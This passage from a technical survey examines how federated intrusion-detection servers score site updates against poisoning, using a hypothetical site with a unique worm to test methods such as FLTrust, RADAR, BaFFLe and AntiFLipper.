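Suppose the root dataset has 10,000 flows, of which 9,500 are benign, 495 come from floods and scans, and five come from the worm. Adding site 7's update lets the shared model flag all five worm flows, but it also causes false alarms on ten more benign flows, about 0.1 per cent of the benign total.

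| | Without site 7 | With site 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Worm flows missed | 5 | 0 |
| False alarms | 50 | 60 |
| Accuracy | 99.45% | 99.40% |

Site 7's update lowers accuracy by 0.05 percentage points. A missed worm and a false alarm reduce accuracy equally, so the update would have had to add fewer than five false alarms to raise it. If the ordinary sites' updates barely change accuracy, a server that removes the two worst sites will remove site 7.

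Scoring updates by loss could reverse that decision. Suppose site 7's update raises the probability of the correct label from 0.001 to 0.9 on each worm flow. The loss per flow drops from 6.9 to 0.1, which saves 34 over the five flows. If the ten new false alarms are benign flows whose probability of being benign fell from 0.9 to 0.4, they add about 8 to the total loss, so the update looks like a large improvement. But if the root dataset lacks the five worm flows, the server sees only the increase of 8, and site 7 probably gets the worst score of any honest site.

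Fang and colleagues tested both versions on handwritten digits, with 100 sites, 20 of them malicious, and 100 validation examples. Under an attack designed for the trimmed mean, loss-based rejection reduced that rule's error rate from 0.23 to 0.12, the same as with no attack. Under an attack designed for Krum, it reduced Krum's error rate only from 0.72 to 0.58. Error-based rejection sometimes increased the error rate, as it did for the median under the trimmed-mean attack, from 0.19 to 0.25. Fang and colleagues attribute such increases to the removal of honest models. They also warn that rejection slows the shared model's adaptation to new data, because the server may wrongly reject updates based on that data as attacks.

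The fixed quota is also a problem for site 7, because the server removes $c$ sites in every round even if all ten are honest. Valadi, Qiu and colleagues (2023) argue in *FedVal* that a server has to set such quotas high, because it doesn't know how many sites are malicious and random selection will put more attackers than average in some rounds. A site with unique data may then never contribute to the shared model.

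### Scoring each class separately

Per-class scoring stops the benign flows from dominating the result. Balanced accuracy, one such score, is the unweighted average of the recall on each class. In the example above, with benign traffic, floods and scans, and the worm as three classes, site 7's update raises balanced accuracy from 0.665 to 0.998. If flows are labelled only "attack" or "benign", it rises from 0.992 to 0.997, a gain that other small changes could easily outweigh. The server therefore needs examples of every threat the model should detect, each labelled with the specific threat. With only five worm flows, each one changes the worm's recall by 20 percentage points, so the score will have a wide confidence interval.

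FedVal doesn't remove a set number of updates, but weights each one by how well the site's model performs on the server's data and how much it reduces bias against poorly served groups. Valadi and colleagues report that accuracy on under-represented labels rose from 32 to 53 per cent, and that ten validation examples per class can be enough for substantial protection. They tested it on two image collections and one of census records, so it is unclear whether ten network flows would be enough to represent a worm.

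To check a claim about a worm, the server needs both examples of the worm and benign traffic that resembles it, including traffic from vulnerability scanners and remote-administration tools. Suppose the malicious firm labels its rivals' inventory program as a worm. If the root dataset has no traffic from that program, the false rule doesn't lower benign recall, and the update passes. Even with benign traffic that resembles the supposed threat, an attacker can train honestly on every class in the root dataset and add one false rule about traffic missing from it.

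### WeiDetect's cut-off and validation data

Sameera, Vinod and colleagues (2025), in *WeiDetect*, applied the scoring method to network traffic. The server computes the F1 score $V_i$ of each site's model on its own validation set. It then fits a Weibull distribution, a flexible curve that engineers often use for failure times, to those scores, and calculates

$$F(V_i) = 1 - \exp\!\left(-\left(\frac{V_i}{\lambda}\right)^{\beta}\right)$$

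where $\lambda$ sets the scale of the curve and $\beta$ its shape. $F(V_i)$ is the share of models that the fitted curve would put below site $i$'s score. The server keeps the $T$ sites with the highest values and averages their models equally.

The Weibull fit does not affect which sites the server keeps, because it preserves their order by F1 score. With $\lambda=0.9$ and $\beta=20$, for example, F1 scores of 0.75, 0.85 and 0.95 become 0.03, 0.27 and 0.95. Keeping the top $T$ therefore removes a fixed number of sites with the lowest F1 scores, whatever the curve. The fit would matter if the server removed only models below some probability, because it could then keep every model in a round where they all did well. Sameera and colleagues do not give the value of $T$ they used.

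They also intend the filter to remove some honest models. They explain that a site with too few examples of some classes can produce a "low-quality" model that resembles a malicious one, and they want to exclude both. Site 7 may well be such a site if the worm has crowded out its everyday traffic.

The choice of validation data makes this worse. According to the paper, the server builds its fixed validation set from prior knowledge or expert insight, and includes only examples that a model already classifies correctly with a probability above 0.9. A new worm that the current model misses cannot meet that condition, so the validation set leaves out the traffic on which site 7 could show an improvement.

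The tests used 20 sites, three of them malicious, with data spread unevenly across the sites. The attackers either flipped labels or slightly altered the features of some training examples to mislead the model. The table shows F1 scores when the attackers poisoned half their examples of one class.

| Dataset and attack | Krum | Median | FLAME | WeiDetect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIC-Darknet2020, altered features | 75.3 | 73.3 | 83.6 | 88.1 |
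| CIC-Darknet2020, flipped labels | 76.3 | 72.3 | 72.5 | 88.7 |
| CSE-CIC-IDS2018, altered features | 92.6 | 87.5 | 93.4 | 93.2 |
| CSE-CIC-IDS2018, flipped labels | 93.3 | 92.5 | 94.2 | 94.3 |

WeiDetect's advantage is large on the first dataset and small or absent on the second. Its effect on the attacked class is more impressive. On CIC-Darknet2020, altering 10 per cent of the attackers' examples of one class cut recall on that class from 76 to 4 per cent under plain averaging, while WeiDetect kept it at 75 per cent. That damage would have been much less visible in overall F1.

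Neither dataset tests site 7's situation. CIC-Darknet2020 divides traffic by whether it uses the Tor anonymity network or a virtual private network, and has no attack classes. The eight CSE-CIC-IDS2018 classes the paper lists are all attacks, so the detector apparently had to tell attacks apart but not recognise benign traffic. Each site received a random share of each class, and Sameera and colleagues did not reserve a class for one honest site or report how many honest models the filter removed.

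WeiDetect also seems to need a lot of validation data on the second dataset, where the server had to use at least 90 per cent of its validation set to beat the other defences. On CIC-Darknet2020, it had to use 10 to 60 per cent, depending on the attack.

### The accuracy of an attacker's own model

A simpler test ignores the shared model and looks for a site whose own model performs badly. Muallem, Kausar and colleagues (2026), in *BRFID*, measured how clearly this test reveals a site that flips labels. They divided CICIDS2017, a standard collection of attack and benign traffic, among three sites, one of which flipped the labels of a random share of its training flows. Each site trained a random forest of 100 decision trees, which classifies a flow by majority vote. The server combined all 300 trees into one shared forest instead of averaging parameters.

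| Labels flipped | Attacker's own accuracy | Shared forest's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 99.96% | 99.96% |
| 20% | 99.82% | 99.94% |
| 40% | 97.65% | 99.94% |
| 60% | 84.33% | 99.96% |

Muallem and colleagues propose that a server with a shared validation set could flag the attacker at 40 per cent or more, because the honest sites' accuracy stays above 99.8 per cent. The difference is clear in this federation, but partly because the honest sites were so similar. They sent 60 per cent of each attack type to one main site and shared out the rest, and every site had at least 10 per cent attack traffic, so no honest site's data was narrow enough for it to do badly on the common test.

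An honest site with narrow data could look much like the attacker. Suppose a fifth of the test flows are attacks, and an honest site has recorded only one type, which makes up a quarter of them. If its model classifies all benign traffic correctly and misses every other type of attack, its accuracy is 85 per cent. A server that flags the attacker for an accuracy of 84.33 per cent would probably flag this site too. An attacker that relabelled only the worm as benign would be harder to spot than either, because this would lower accuracy by at most 0.05 percentage points on the 10,000-flow root dataset above.

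The shared forest was safe because the 200 honest trees outvoted the attacker's 100, but the same vote would also suppress detection of a threat that only one site had recorded. If only one of the three sites had recorded the worm, the 200 trees trained without it would outvote that site's 100. Muallem and colleagues expect parameter averaging to be more vulnerable to the attack and plan to test this.

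All the figures come from one simulation run. In the last row of the table, the attacker's model reached 84 per cent even though the site had flipped 60 per cent of its labels at random. With most of its labels wrong, a model that learned them should be wrong more often than right, and the paper does not explain the discrepancy.

### Comparing each update with the server's own

Cao, Fang and colleagues (2020), in *FLTrust*, use the root dataset to produce a reference. In each round, the server trains the current shared model on the root dataset, just as a site would, and obtains its own update $\Delta_0$. It gives site $i$ the trust score

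$$T_i = \max\!\left(0,\; \frac{\Delta_i \cdot \Delta_0}{\|\Delta_i\|\,\|\Delta_0\|}\right)$$

which is the cosine similarity between the two updates, or zero if they point in opposing directions. The server then rescales every update to the length of its own and takes the weighted average:

$$\Delta = \frac{1}{\sum_{j=1}^{n} T_j}\sum_{i=1}^{n} T_i\,\frac{\|\Delta_0\|}{\|\Delta_i\|}\,\Delta_i$$

Rescaling stops an attacker from gaining influence by enlarging its update. When Cao and colleagues left it out in a test on handwritten digits, such an attack raised the error rate from 0.05 to 0.94. Leaving out the cut at zero raised the error rate to 0.28 even without an attack.

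To apply the formula to the worm, suppose the root dataset has no worm traffic and the reference update has length 1. Site 7's update has a part of length 1 in the same direction as the reference, and a worm part of length 3 at right angles to it. Its total length is $\sqrt{10}$, or 3.16, so its trust score is 1/3.16, or 0.316. Rescaling cuts its worm part from 3 to 0.949. If the other nine sites each have a trust score of 0.9, the worm part of the combined update is

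$$\frac{0.316 \times 0.949}{9 \times 0.9 + 0.316} \approx 0.036$$

compared with 0.3 under a plain average. Unlike the median, FLTrust lets some of the worm's change through, but only about an eighth of what averaging would.

A stronger signal does not necessarily give a site more influence. The table lists results for different lengths of the part of a site's update that the reference lacks. That part may come from a real worm or a false rule.

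| Length of unusual part | Trust score | Added to shared model, FLTrust | Added, plain average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.894 | 0.044 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 0.707 | 0.057 | 0.1 |
| 3 | 0.316 | 0.036 | 0.3 |
| 10 | 0.100 | 0.012 | 1.0 |

The influence peaks when the unusual part is as long as the common part. An attacker who knows the formula can aim for that length, but the length of an honest site's unusual part depends on its data, so site 7 can end up with less influence than an attacker promoting a false rule.

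The worm's share also shrinks as training goes on. Once the shared model has learned about floods and scans, the reference update and the common part of site 7's update both become small. If both fall to 0.1 while the worm part stays at 3 and the other trust scores don't change, the worm part of the combined update drops to about 0.0004. Site 7 could also lose all its weight, because training on data without worms may push the detector's worm output down, as it does at the other nine sites. Site 7's trust score is zero if the reference moves down in the worm direction by more than a third of the distance it moves in the common direction.

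Suppose the server adds worm traffic to the root dataset, and the reference now has a common part of 0.8 and a worm part of 0.6. Site 7's trust score rises to 0.82, above the ordinary sites' 0.72, and the worm part of the combined update triples to 0.107.

### Evidence for FLTrust

Cao and colleagues prove that the model FLTrust trains stays within a bounded distance of the best model, however many sites are malicious. The proof assumes convexity conditions on the loss and that every site's data and the root dataset come from the same distribution. The second assumption is false in a federation where only site 7 has the worm.

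The main FLTrust experiments used five image datasets and one of smartphone sensor readings, usually with 100 sites, 20 per cent of them malicious, and 100 root examples. They also included an adaptive attack, in which the attacker knows everything about the federation and optimises its updates against FLTrust. On digit images spread unevenly across the sites, FLTrust's error rate under this attack was 0.06, compared with 0.22 for the trimmed mean and 0.90 for the median. But about half the images of each digit went to one group of ten sites and the rest to the other groups, so no digit was held by only one site.

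Cao and colleagues tested the effect of an unrepresentative root dataset by drawing a growing share of its 100 examples from a single digit and measuring the error rate.

| Root examples from one digit | No attack | Flipped labels | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (balanced) | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.06 |
| 60% | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.13 |
| 80% | 0.11 | 0.25 | 0.90 |
| 100% | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.90 |

At 80 per cent, each of the other nine digits has only about two root examples, yet the model still works fairly well with no attacker. It fails when those digits are missing. Having a few examples of each class therefore seems to matter more than having the right proportions, at least for simple images. On small colour photographs, the error reached 0.90 at 80 per cent even without an attack. Cao and colleagues did not test leaving out only one class, which would have been closer to a root dataset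 that lacks only the worm.

In *When Does Trust Help?*, Tusar and Sazid (2026) tested FLTrust on intrusion data with ten sites, two of them malicious, and a root dataset of at least 1,024 flows kept separate from the sites' data. The malicious sites reversed the signs of their updates and planted a backdoor that made the detector accept any attack flow with a certain value, the trigger, added to its features. Tusar and Sazid also tested their own method, RepGuard, which scores each site by its model's accuracy on the root dataset and by how closely the model's inner features and outputs match those of a model trained on that dataset. The results are averages over six runs with a strong trigger.

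| Dataset | Measure | Plain average | FLTrust | RepGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSE-CIC-IDS2018 | Macro-F1 | 0.296 | 0.626 | 0.683 |
| | Backdoor success | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.97 |
| NF-UNSW-NB15-v2 | Macro-F1 | 0.123 | 0.171 | 0.179 |
| | Backdoor success | 0.999 | 0.586 | 0.570 |

On the first dataset, the root data roughly doubled macro-F1 but did almost nothing against the backdoor. A further test, with a weaker trigger, suggests that this was because the server had no examples of triggered flows. The backdoor succeeded against RepGuard 49 per cent of the time, but the rate fell to 12 per cent when Tusar and Sazid gave the server the attacker's exact trigger so that it could add triggered flows to its test. A real server would rarely know the trigger or have examples of the worm.

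The study shows little about how these methods affect honest sites. RepGuard keeps only six of the ten sites each round, so it discards at least two honest ones, but Tusar and Sazid did not report which. They also rebuilt P4P, a rival defence, from its published description. Their version scored a macro-F1 of 0.275 on CSE-CIC-IDS2018, slightly below plain averaging, and they suspect it excluded honest sites with skewed data. NF-UNSW-NB15-v2 includes a worm class, but they considered its five samples too few for any method to learn from.

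### Covering a threat that only one site has seen

A server operator can pay people to write and label a hundred handwritten digits. Cao and colleagues cite Google, which had employees type on its phone keyboard to create a root dataset for next-word prediction. Security staff can similarly collect benign traffic and run well-known attacks, but they cannot record a worm that has reached only one site.

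Random sampling from past traffic is unlikely to help either. If a pool of 100,000 flows contains five worm flows, a random sample of 1,024 has about a 5 per cent chance of including any of them. Public datasets offer more kinds of attack, but their traffic comes from other networks. Detectors often transfer badly between networks, so an honest site could score low against such a root dataset for reasons unrelated to poisoning.

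The obvious source is site 7, but if the server adds the site's flow records to the root dataset without checking them, it tests the site's update against the site's own data. A malicious site could send invented flows along with its invented update, and the update would pass. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that FLTrust may fail if someone poisons the root dataset, so unchecked records could also make the server misjudge the other nine sites.

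Site 7 could instead send a copy of the worm. The server's analysts could run it on isolated machines, confirm that it spreads, and record the traffic, though the recordings would carry traces of the laboratory's equipment. They could check a suspicious file for a malware detector in the same way. The method is less useful when a person breaks in with ordinary tools, because there may be no program to run and the site may not want to reveal its records. Cao and colleagues suggest future work on root datasets with several levels of trust, which might let a server give donated flows less influence than those its own staff recorded.

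Once the server has verified worm traffic, it could train the shared model on that traffic directly. If it had only a few samples, Site 7's update would still be useful, because a small verified set may be enough to judge an update but not to replace it. On handwritten digits, a model trained only on FLTrust's 100 root examples had an error rate of 0.21, compared with 0.05 for the federated model those examples helped to supervise.

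Error-based scores depend heavily on which data the server holds, but some other scoring methods may depend on it less. *Federated Behavioural Planes* (2024) compares models partly by their counterfactuals, which are altered inputs that would change a model's answer. In one experiment, the server's validation set contained no data from one honest site, yet that site's combined behavioural score stayed within the range of the other honest sites and clearly apart from the malicious ones. According to the paper, this result is preliminary, and an under-represented site should produce counterfactuals similar to other sites'. That may not hold for a site that has learned to recognise an entirely new threat.

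A root dataset also goes out of date. If the server refreshes it every three months, a worm that appears at a random time will be missing from it for six weeks on average, and longer if nobody has verified the worm by the next refresh. Benign traffic changes too. When several companies install a new backup program, their honest updates will move away from a reference based on last year's traffic, while an attacker who trains mostly on old traffic will keep a high trust score.

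Refreshing the root dataset regularly does not resolve disagreements about labels. Whichever label the dataset gives to remote-administration traffic, the server will penalise either the IT support firm or the bank for an honest update. The other sites could test updates on their own recent traffic, using their own labels, but none of them has examples of the worm either.

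## Having the other sites test an update

A root dataset covers only the traffic that the server's staff thought to collect. The ten sites together hold far more, most of it recent and labelled. Cross-evaluation lets the server use that traffic without seeing it. The server sends each site's model to the other sites, which run it on their own data and report how well it did. Busnel and Lavaur argue that this suits intrusion detection because a server cannot build a representative dataset without access to the sites' data.

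### A matrix of scores

Lavaur and colleagues collect the reports in a matrix $M$ with one row and one column for each site, where

$$M_{ij} = \text{the score of site } j\text{'s model on site } i\text{'s data}$$

The score can be accuracy, F1 or loss. Row $i$ holds the scores that site $i$ gives all the models, and column $j$ holds the scores that site $j$'s model receives.

The number of tests grows with the square of the number of sites. If each site tests every other site's model, ten sites run 90 tests per round, and each site downloads nine models, or 90 megabytes if a model takes up 10 megabytes. A thousand devices would run almost a million tests per round, and each would download about 10 gigabytes. Busnel, Lavaur and colleagues, in *Apprentissage fédéré cherche modèles de qualité, bonne réputation exigée*, call the overhead substantial but acceptable for a small federation of well-equipped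 organisations. Lavaur and colleagues don't expect the method to scale to detectors that run on individual devices.

Cross-evaluation also exposes more information than ordinary federated learning, in which only the server sees a site's model. Here every member sees it, and a model can reveal information about its training data. Busnel and colleagues suggest reducing this risk with differential privacy or secure enclaves, which are protected areas of a processor that the machine's owner can't inspect. The server can also guess from the scores that something has happened on a site's network, for example if site 7 suddenly gives low scores to every model but its own. Any malicious member that receives site 7's model can copy it in the next round, which is all the mimic attack requires.

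### How RADAR turns scores into weights

RADAR (2024) is the most developed version of this idea for intrusion detection. It assumes that sites with similar data will judge the models similarly. Lavaur and colleagues had checked this assumption in an early test where ten sites trained on four intrusion datasets for ten rounds. When they clustered the rows of the matrix, the groups matched the datasets well, though the match varied between rounds.

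Each round of RADAR begins with the sites training locally and evaluating one another's models. The server then computes the cosine similarity between each pair of sites' evaluations, ignoring the models' parameters. A different evaluation of one model can be enough to separate two sites.

Next, the server groups the sites by hierarchical clustering. Every site starts as its own group, and the server repeatedly merges the two closest groups until the closest remaining pair is farther apart than a threshold. RADAR derives the threshold from the average distance between the initial groups, so nobody has to choose the number of groups in advance. Each group then gets its own shared model, built only from its members' models.

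Within a group, a site's weight depends on its reputation, which RADAR models with a Dirichlet distribution. Models of this kind keep a count of the ratings that a site has received at each level, such as poor, fair and good. In a common form, the reputation of site $j$ is

$$R_j = \frac{\sum_k v_k\,(c_{jk}+a_k)}{\sum_k (c_{jk}+a_k)}$$

where $v_k$ is the value of level $k$, $c_{jk}$ is the number of ratings at that level, and $a_k$ is a small starting count. With values of 0, 0.5 and 1 and starting counts of 1, four good ratings give a reputation of 0.79, and forty give 0.97. Two good ratings and two poor ones give 0.5.

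Before using the ratings, RADAR gives less weight to raters whose scores differ from those of the rest of the group, so that a few colluding sites can't easily raise one another's reputations or ruin another site's. It also reduces the weight of old ratings exponentially. If the weight halves each round, a rating from five rounds ago counts for 1/32 of a new one.

Busnel and colleagues tracked the weights in a group of three honest sites and two attackers. When the attackers stopped poisoning their data in round 3, their weights gradually recovered. When the attackers started honestly and then poisoned more and more of their data, their weights dropped quickly.

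### RADAR on four networks

To make the sites differ, Busnel and colleagues divided the federation into groups and gave each group one of four datasets: CSE-CIC-IDS2018, Bot-IoT, ToN_IoT or UNSW-NB15. All four versions had the same features. The attackers corrupted labels, either for one class (targeted) or evenly across the classes (untargeted). Each cell below gives the average accuracy and then the attack success rate, both in per cent. The attack success rate is the miss rate on the chosen class for targeted attacks and the error rate for untargeted ones.

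| Scenario | RADAR | FoolsGold | FedAvg, all sites | FedAvg within each dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted: no attacker | 99.07 / 0.00 | 55.04 / 5.17 | 79.49 / 5.10 | 99.24 / 0.09 |
| One attacker | 99.06 / 0.00 | 60.51 / 93.82 | 77.38 / 6.73 | 99.22 / 0.45 |
| Colluding minority | 98.96 / 0.00 | 54.64 / 2.97 | 78.48 / 9.99 | 98.33 / 53.40 |
| Colluding majority | 98.28 / 73.39 | 85.10 / 8.10 | 79.40 / 17.65 | 98.22 / 59.36 |
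| Untargeted: no attacker | 99.07 / 0.09 | 55.04 / 0.39 | 79.49 / 33.30 | 99.24 / 0.06 |
| One attacker | 98.96 / 0.08 | 49.56 / 99.89 | 78.38 / 54.70 | 99.22 / 0.12 |
| Colluding minority | 98.98 / 0.10 | 49.67 / 0.04 | 72.47 / 44.53 | 97.69 / 6.26 |
| Colluding majority | 98.96 / 0.08 | 69.09 / 38.98 | 81.87 / 59.49 | 75.66 / 94.36 |

The untargeted success rates don't equal 100 minus the average accuracy, so they probably cover only the sites in the attacked group.

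Without an attacker, RADAR almost matched a version of FedAvg that was given the sites already sorted by dataset. FoolsGold did badly because it mistook honest sites that shared a dataset for colluders. A lone attacker kept its full weight under FoolsGold and succeeded almost completely.

The last column helps separate the effects of grouping and reputation. Grouping by dataset was nearly enough by itself against one attacker, but it left a miss rate of 53 per cent against a targeted, colluding minority. RADAR reduced that rate to zero, so reputation probably accounts for most of the improvement.

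RADAR failed only against a targeted attack by a colluding majority, which succeeded more often than it did against the grouped version of FedAvg. The clustering isolated untargeted attackers even when they were in the majority, because their opinions were so unusual. Targeted attackers changed only one class, so they stayed in the same group as the honest sites, where the side with more members gets the better reputation.

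Suppose a group has three colluding sites and two honest ones, and every site rates its own side 1 and the other side 0.8. With equally weighted ratings, the colluding sites average 0.90 and the honest ones 0.85. If the server instead weights each rater by its average similarity to the other four members, with a similarity of 1 within a side and 0.5 between sides, the averages become 0.91 and 0.84. Giving unusual raters less weight therefore widens the attackers' lead. The attackers don't need to lie about their ratings, because testing the models on their own relabelled data would produce ratings like these.

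Grouping also made this attack more effective. Its success rate was 18 per cent under FedAvg with all the sites together, where honest sites from the other datasets diluted its effect. Even when the attack's success rate was 73 per cent, RADAR's average accuracy was 98.28 per cent, less than a percentage point below its accuracy with no attack.

These are good results for honest sites on unusual networks, as long as other sites have similar traffic. Busnel and colleagues gave each dataset to a group of sites, so every honest site had peers with similar traffic that could rate its model favorably. They didn't include a site that was the only one with a particular threat.

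### Site 7 in the matrix

Suppose a tenth of site 7's flows come from its worm. Site 10 is malicious and has made up a different worm, which accounts for a tenth of its flows. Every model classifies 99 per cent of ordinary traffic correctly at its own site, and the models from sites 7 and 10 raise false alarms on a further 1 per cent of other sites' ordinary traffic. Sites 1 and 2 represent the eight ordinary sites. The matrix below shows the resulting accuracies, with the judging sites in the rows.

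| Tested on data from | Site 1's model | Site 2's model | Site 7's model | Site 10's model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Site 1 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Site 2 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Site 7 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.99 | 0.88 |
| Site 10 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.99 |

The ordinary sites have no samples of the worm, so they can't test whether site 7's model detects it. They can report only the extra false alarms, which lower the model's score from 0.99 to 0.98. Only site 7's data show the benefit, and site 10's invented data show the same benefit for site 10's model. If sites 7 and 10 swapped places, the matrix would not change. The two-worlds argument therefore applies even when every site reports its scores truthfully.

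With all ten sites in the matrix, the cosine distance between two ordinary rows is 0, and the distance from an ordinary row to site 7's is about 0.0007. The average over all pairs is about 0.0003. If RADAR used that average as its threshold, it would merge the eight ordinary sites and leave sites 7 and 10 each in a group of its own. Site 10's false rule would then not harm the other sites, but they would also learn nothing about the real worm. If the worm made up only a thousandth of site 7's flows, site 7 would probably stay in the main group, with a slightly lower reputation because of its false alarms.

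Cross-evaluation is more useful against a false rule that covers other sites' ordinary traffic. Suppose site 10 labels a rival's inventory program as a worm, and the program produces 5 per cent of the rival's flows. The score the rival gives site 10's model would fall from 0.99 to about 0.94. But if only the rival runs the program, its low rating would be unusual, and RADAR would give the rival less weight as a rater.

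A false rule that makes an attack look benign is harder to catch, because only sites with labelled samples of that attack can detect it. For example, the IT support firm's model may treat traffic from a remote-administration tool as harmless. A bank that has recorded an intrusion using that tool would give the model a low score, but a bank that hasn't would find nothing wrong with it.

The matrix also helps a server recognise when one site's data supports another site's update. If site 3 records the same worm as site 7, the ordinary models will score about 0.89 on site 3's data and site 7's model about 0.98. The scores show this agreement even if the two sites changed different parameters to detect the worm, in which case a server that compares updates would miss it. With up to two malicious sites, the server would still need a third site to show the same pattern. RADAR doesn't count such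 agreements as evidence for the other sites. It would probably put sites 3 and 7 in a group of two, and the other eight wouldn't be warned about the worm.

### Voting on the new shared model

In *BaFFLe* (Andreina, Marson and colleagues, 2020), the server combines the updates as usual, then has a random selection of sites check whether the new shared model looks poisoned. Because it doesn't send individual models to other sites, BaFFLe is compatible with secure aggregation, a cryptographic method that reveals the combined update to the server but none of the separate ones.

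Each voter receives the new model and a history of recently accepted models, and runs them all on its own data. For every class $y$, it computes two error rates: the share of its examples that belong to $y$ but get another label, and the share that belong elsewhere but get the label $y$. If $e_y(G)$ is either of these rates for model $G$, the voter records the change

$$v_y = e_y(G_{\text{old}}) - e_y(G_{\text{new}})$$

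for both rates and all classes. A detector with five classes thus gives ten numbers per round.

The voter then checks whether the latest set of changes is an outlier among those from earlier rounds. It uses the local outlier factor, which compares how close a point is to its nearest neighbours with how close those neighbours are to theirs. A value near 1 is ordinary, and a larger value means the point is more isolated. The voter objects if the factor exceeds the average for the last few accepted models. If at least $q$ voters object, the server discards the new model and returns to the previous one.

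Andreina and colleagues tested BaFFLe on photographs and handwritten characters, with ten voters, a quorum of five and a history of 20 rounds. In one attack, a single malicious site trained the model to label cars with striped backgrounds as birds. None of the voters had such pictures, but they detected the attack because it changed the model's errors on other pictures. On the photographs, the voters caught every attack and rejected between 2 and 3 per cent of clean models. The server, using the same test on its own data, rejected between 11 and 19 per cent of clean models.

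These rates come from at most fifteen poisoned models per setting. The method is also sensitive to the length of the history, and with only ten rounds it missed every attack on the handwritten characters. In a further test, the attacker adjusted its update until it passed the check on the attacker's own data. An attacker evidently finds it hard to prepare for data it has never seen, since the voters missed 11 per cent of these attacks in one of three settings and none in the other two. The server alone missed a third in two of the three settings, but when the server and the sites voted together, they missed none.

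But a newly learned worm can look like poisoning to these voters. Suppose the shared model learns to detect site 7's worm in a single round. At the ordinary sites, false worm alarms jump to 1 per cent of flows after twenty rounds at zero. At site 7, where the worm makes up a tenth of the flows, missed worm flows drop from 10 per cent of all flows to almost none. The outlier factor does not depend on the direction of a change, so site 7 may itself vote against the model that has just learned to detect its worm.

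With plain averaging, the model usually learns about a worm more gradually, so the other sites are less likely to object. Andreina and colleagues advise turning BaFFLe on only once the model has stabilised, because honest updates also cause sharp changes early in training. A new threat can cause such changes again in a mature model.

Rejecting the shared model also discards every other site's honest update from that round. In the photograph test, the server drew ten contributors at random from 100 sites, so an attacker would usually be absent from the next round. When the same ten organisations take part in every round, site 7 submits an update that reflects its worm each time, and may set off the same objections.

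### Distrusting sites where the shared model fails

Rahman, Hasan and colleagues (2025), in *AntiFLipper*, ask each site for only one number, the accuracy of the current shared model on the site's own labelled data. They reason that a model shaped mainly by honest sites will do badly on labels that an attacker has flipped. If $a_j$ is the accuracy that site $j$ reports and $\bar a$ is the average, the server updates the site's trust score by

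$$T_j \leftarrow \begin{cases} T_j - \eta(\bar a-a_j)^2 & \text{if } a_j < \bar a\\ T_j + \eta(\bar a-a_j)^2 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

where $\eta$ is 0.1. Every site starts with a trust score of $1/n$. The server sets negative scores to zero, rescales the scores to add up to one and uses them as weights in the average. From the third round on, it counts the rounds in which a site's score is below 0.0005. After six such rounds, which need not be consecutive, it excludes the site permanently.

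The tests used handwritten digits with 100 sites and small colour photographs with 20. In each test, 40 per cent of the sites swapped all their labels in pairs, for example 0 with 1 and 2 with 3. AntiFLipper excluded every malicious site within 18 rounds and never excluded an honest one. When the photographs were spread unevenly across sites, its accuracy averaged 68.2 per cent over the run, compared with 64.6 for the best of eight rivals and 51.0 for plain averaging. But the unevenness was fairly mild, and the attackers mislabelled every class, which makes them much easier to identify than attackers who mislabel only one.

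An honest site facing a threat that the shared model hasn't learned reports the same low accuracy as a label flipper. Suppose a worm outbreak accounts for half of site 7's flows. The shared model is 99 per cent accurate on ordinary traffic but misses the worm, so site 7 reports an accuracy of about 0.5. An attacker who had flipped half its labels would report the same. With the other nine sites at 0.99, site 7's trust score falls from 0.1 to zero by round 6, and the server excludes it in round 11. If the worm accounts for only a tenth of the flows, exclusion takes about 130 rounds, unless the shared model learns to detect the worm first. That becomes less likely as site 7 loses trust, because the server gives steadily less weight to the only updates that teach the model about the worm.

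Rahman and colleagues acknowledge that an honest site with very skewed data may be indistinguishable from a label flipper and that the server may exclude it. FLAD, the method that improved WebDDoS detection in Doriguzzi-Corin and colleagues' experiment, instead gives extra training to sites where the shared model does badly. This helps site 7 if it is honest, but it would also give a label flipper more influence. A low score shows that the shared model and the site's labels disagree, but neither method can determine which is right.

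The method takes little extra computation. When a site trains for three passes, testing the model on all of its data adds about 11 per cent, and testing on a tenth of the data adds about 1 per cent. But sharing even one number per round reveals something about the data. Rahman and colleagues note that differential privacy could limit this, but they haven't tested how the added noise would affect detection.

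### Dishonest scores

With any of these methods, a site can lie about its test results. In cross-evaluation, a malicious site can give one competitor a low score, because it knows whose model it is judging, or at least receives each model separately. If two malicious sites give site 7's model a score of 0 and the other seven judges give it 0.98, the average drops to 0.76. The median stays at 0.98, but it would also discard an unusually informative score from a second site with the worm. RADAR's discount for unusual raters makes the same tradeoff.

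RADAR groups sites by the scores they send, so an attacker could also try to enter a chosen group by imitating its members' likely scores. The attacker would still need a model good enough to earn a reputation there, which rules out crude poisoning but not a small targeted change backed by enough accomplices.

BaFFLe's voters can't single out one contributor, but they can vote against a clean model to stop training or stay silent about a poisoned one. Let $m$ be the number of malicious voters among $n$, and let $r$ be the share of honest voters whose data reveal the attack. The quorum has to satisfy

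$$m < q \le r(n-m)$$

so that the malicious voters can't reject a clean model by themselves, and the honest voters who notice an attack can reject it without help. From the attacks designed to evade detection, Andreina and colleagues estimate that about half the honest voters notice in the worst case. Ten voters can then include at most 3.33 malicious ones in theory.

The quorum of five used in the tests is too high if one of the ten voters is malicious and only half of the other nine notice an attack. Only four or five voters would then object, and four is not enough. A quorum of four would tolerate two malicious voters, but those two could block a clean model if two honest voters also objected by mistake. Andreina and colleagues describe an attacker that sends poisoned updates but report no experiment in which voters lie.

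The condition is hardest to meet when the attack hides a threat that only one site sees. If an attacker makes the shared model stop detecting the worm without side effects, only site 7 can notice. The quorum must be at least two votes to withstand even one dishonest voter, so site 7's objection alone would not stop the update.

AntiFLipper is especially easy to deceive. A label flipper that reports the average accuracy loses no trust, and one that reports a perfect score gains some, while site 7 loses trust for truthfully reporting its low accuracy. Rahman and colleagues therefore assume that each site runs the training and testing in a protected environment that it can't alter. They mention remote attestation, by which a machine proves to the server that it is running the approved program. This would prevent a site from changing its score after the test, but the site could still load invented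 flows beforehand, and the approved program would then report a correct score for false data.

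## Deciding what to do with an update that remains unexplained

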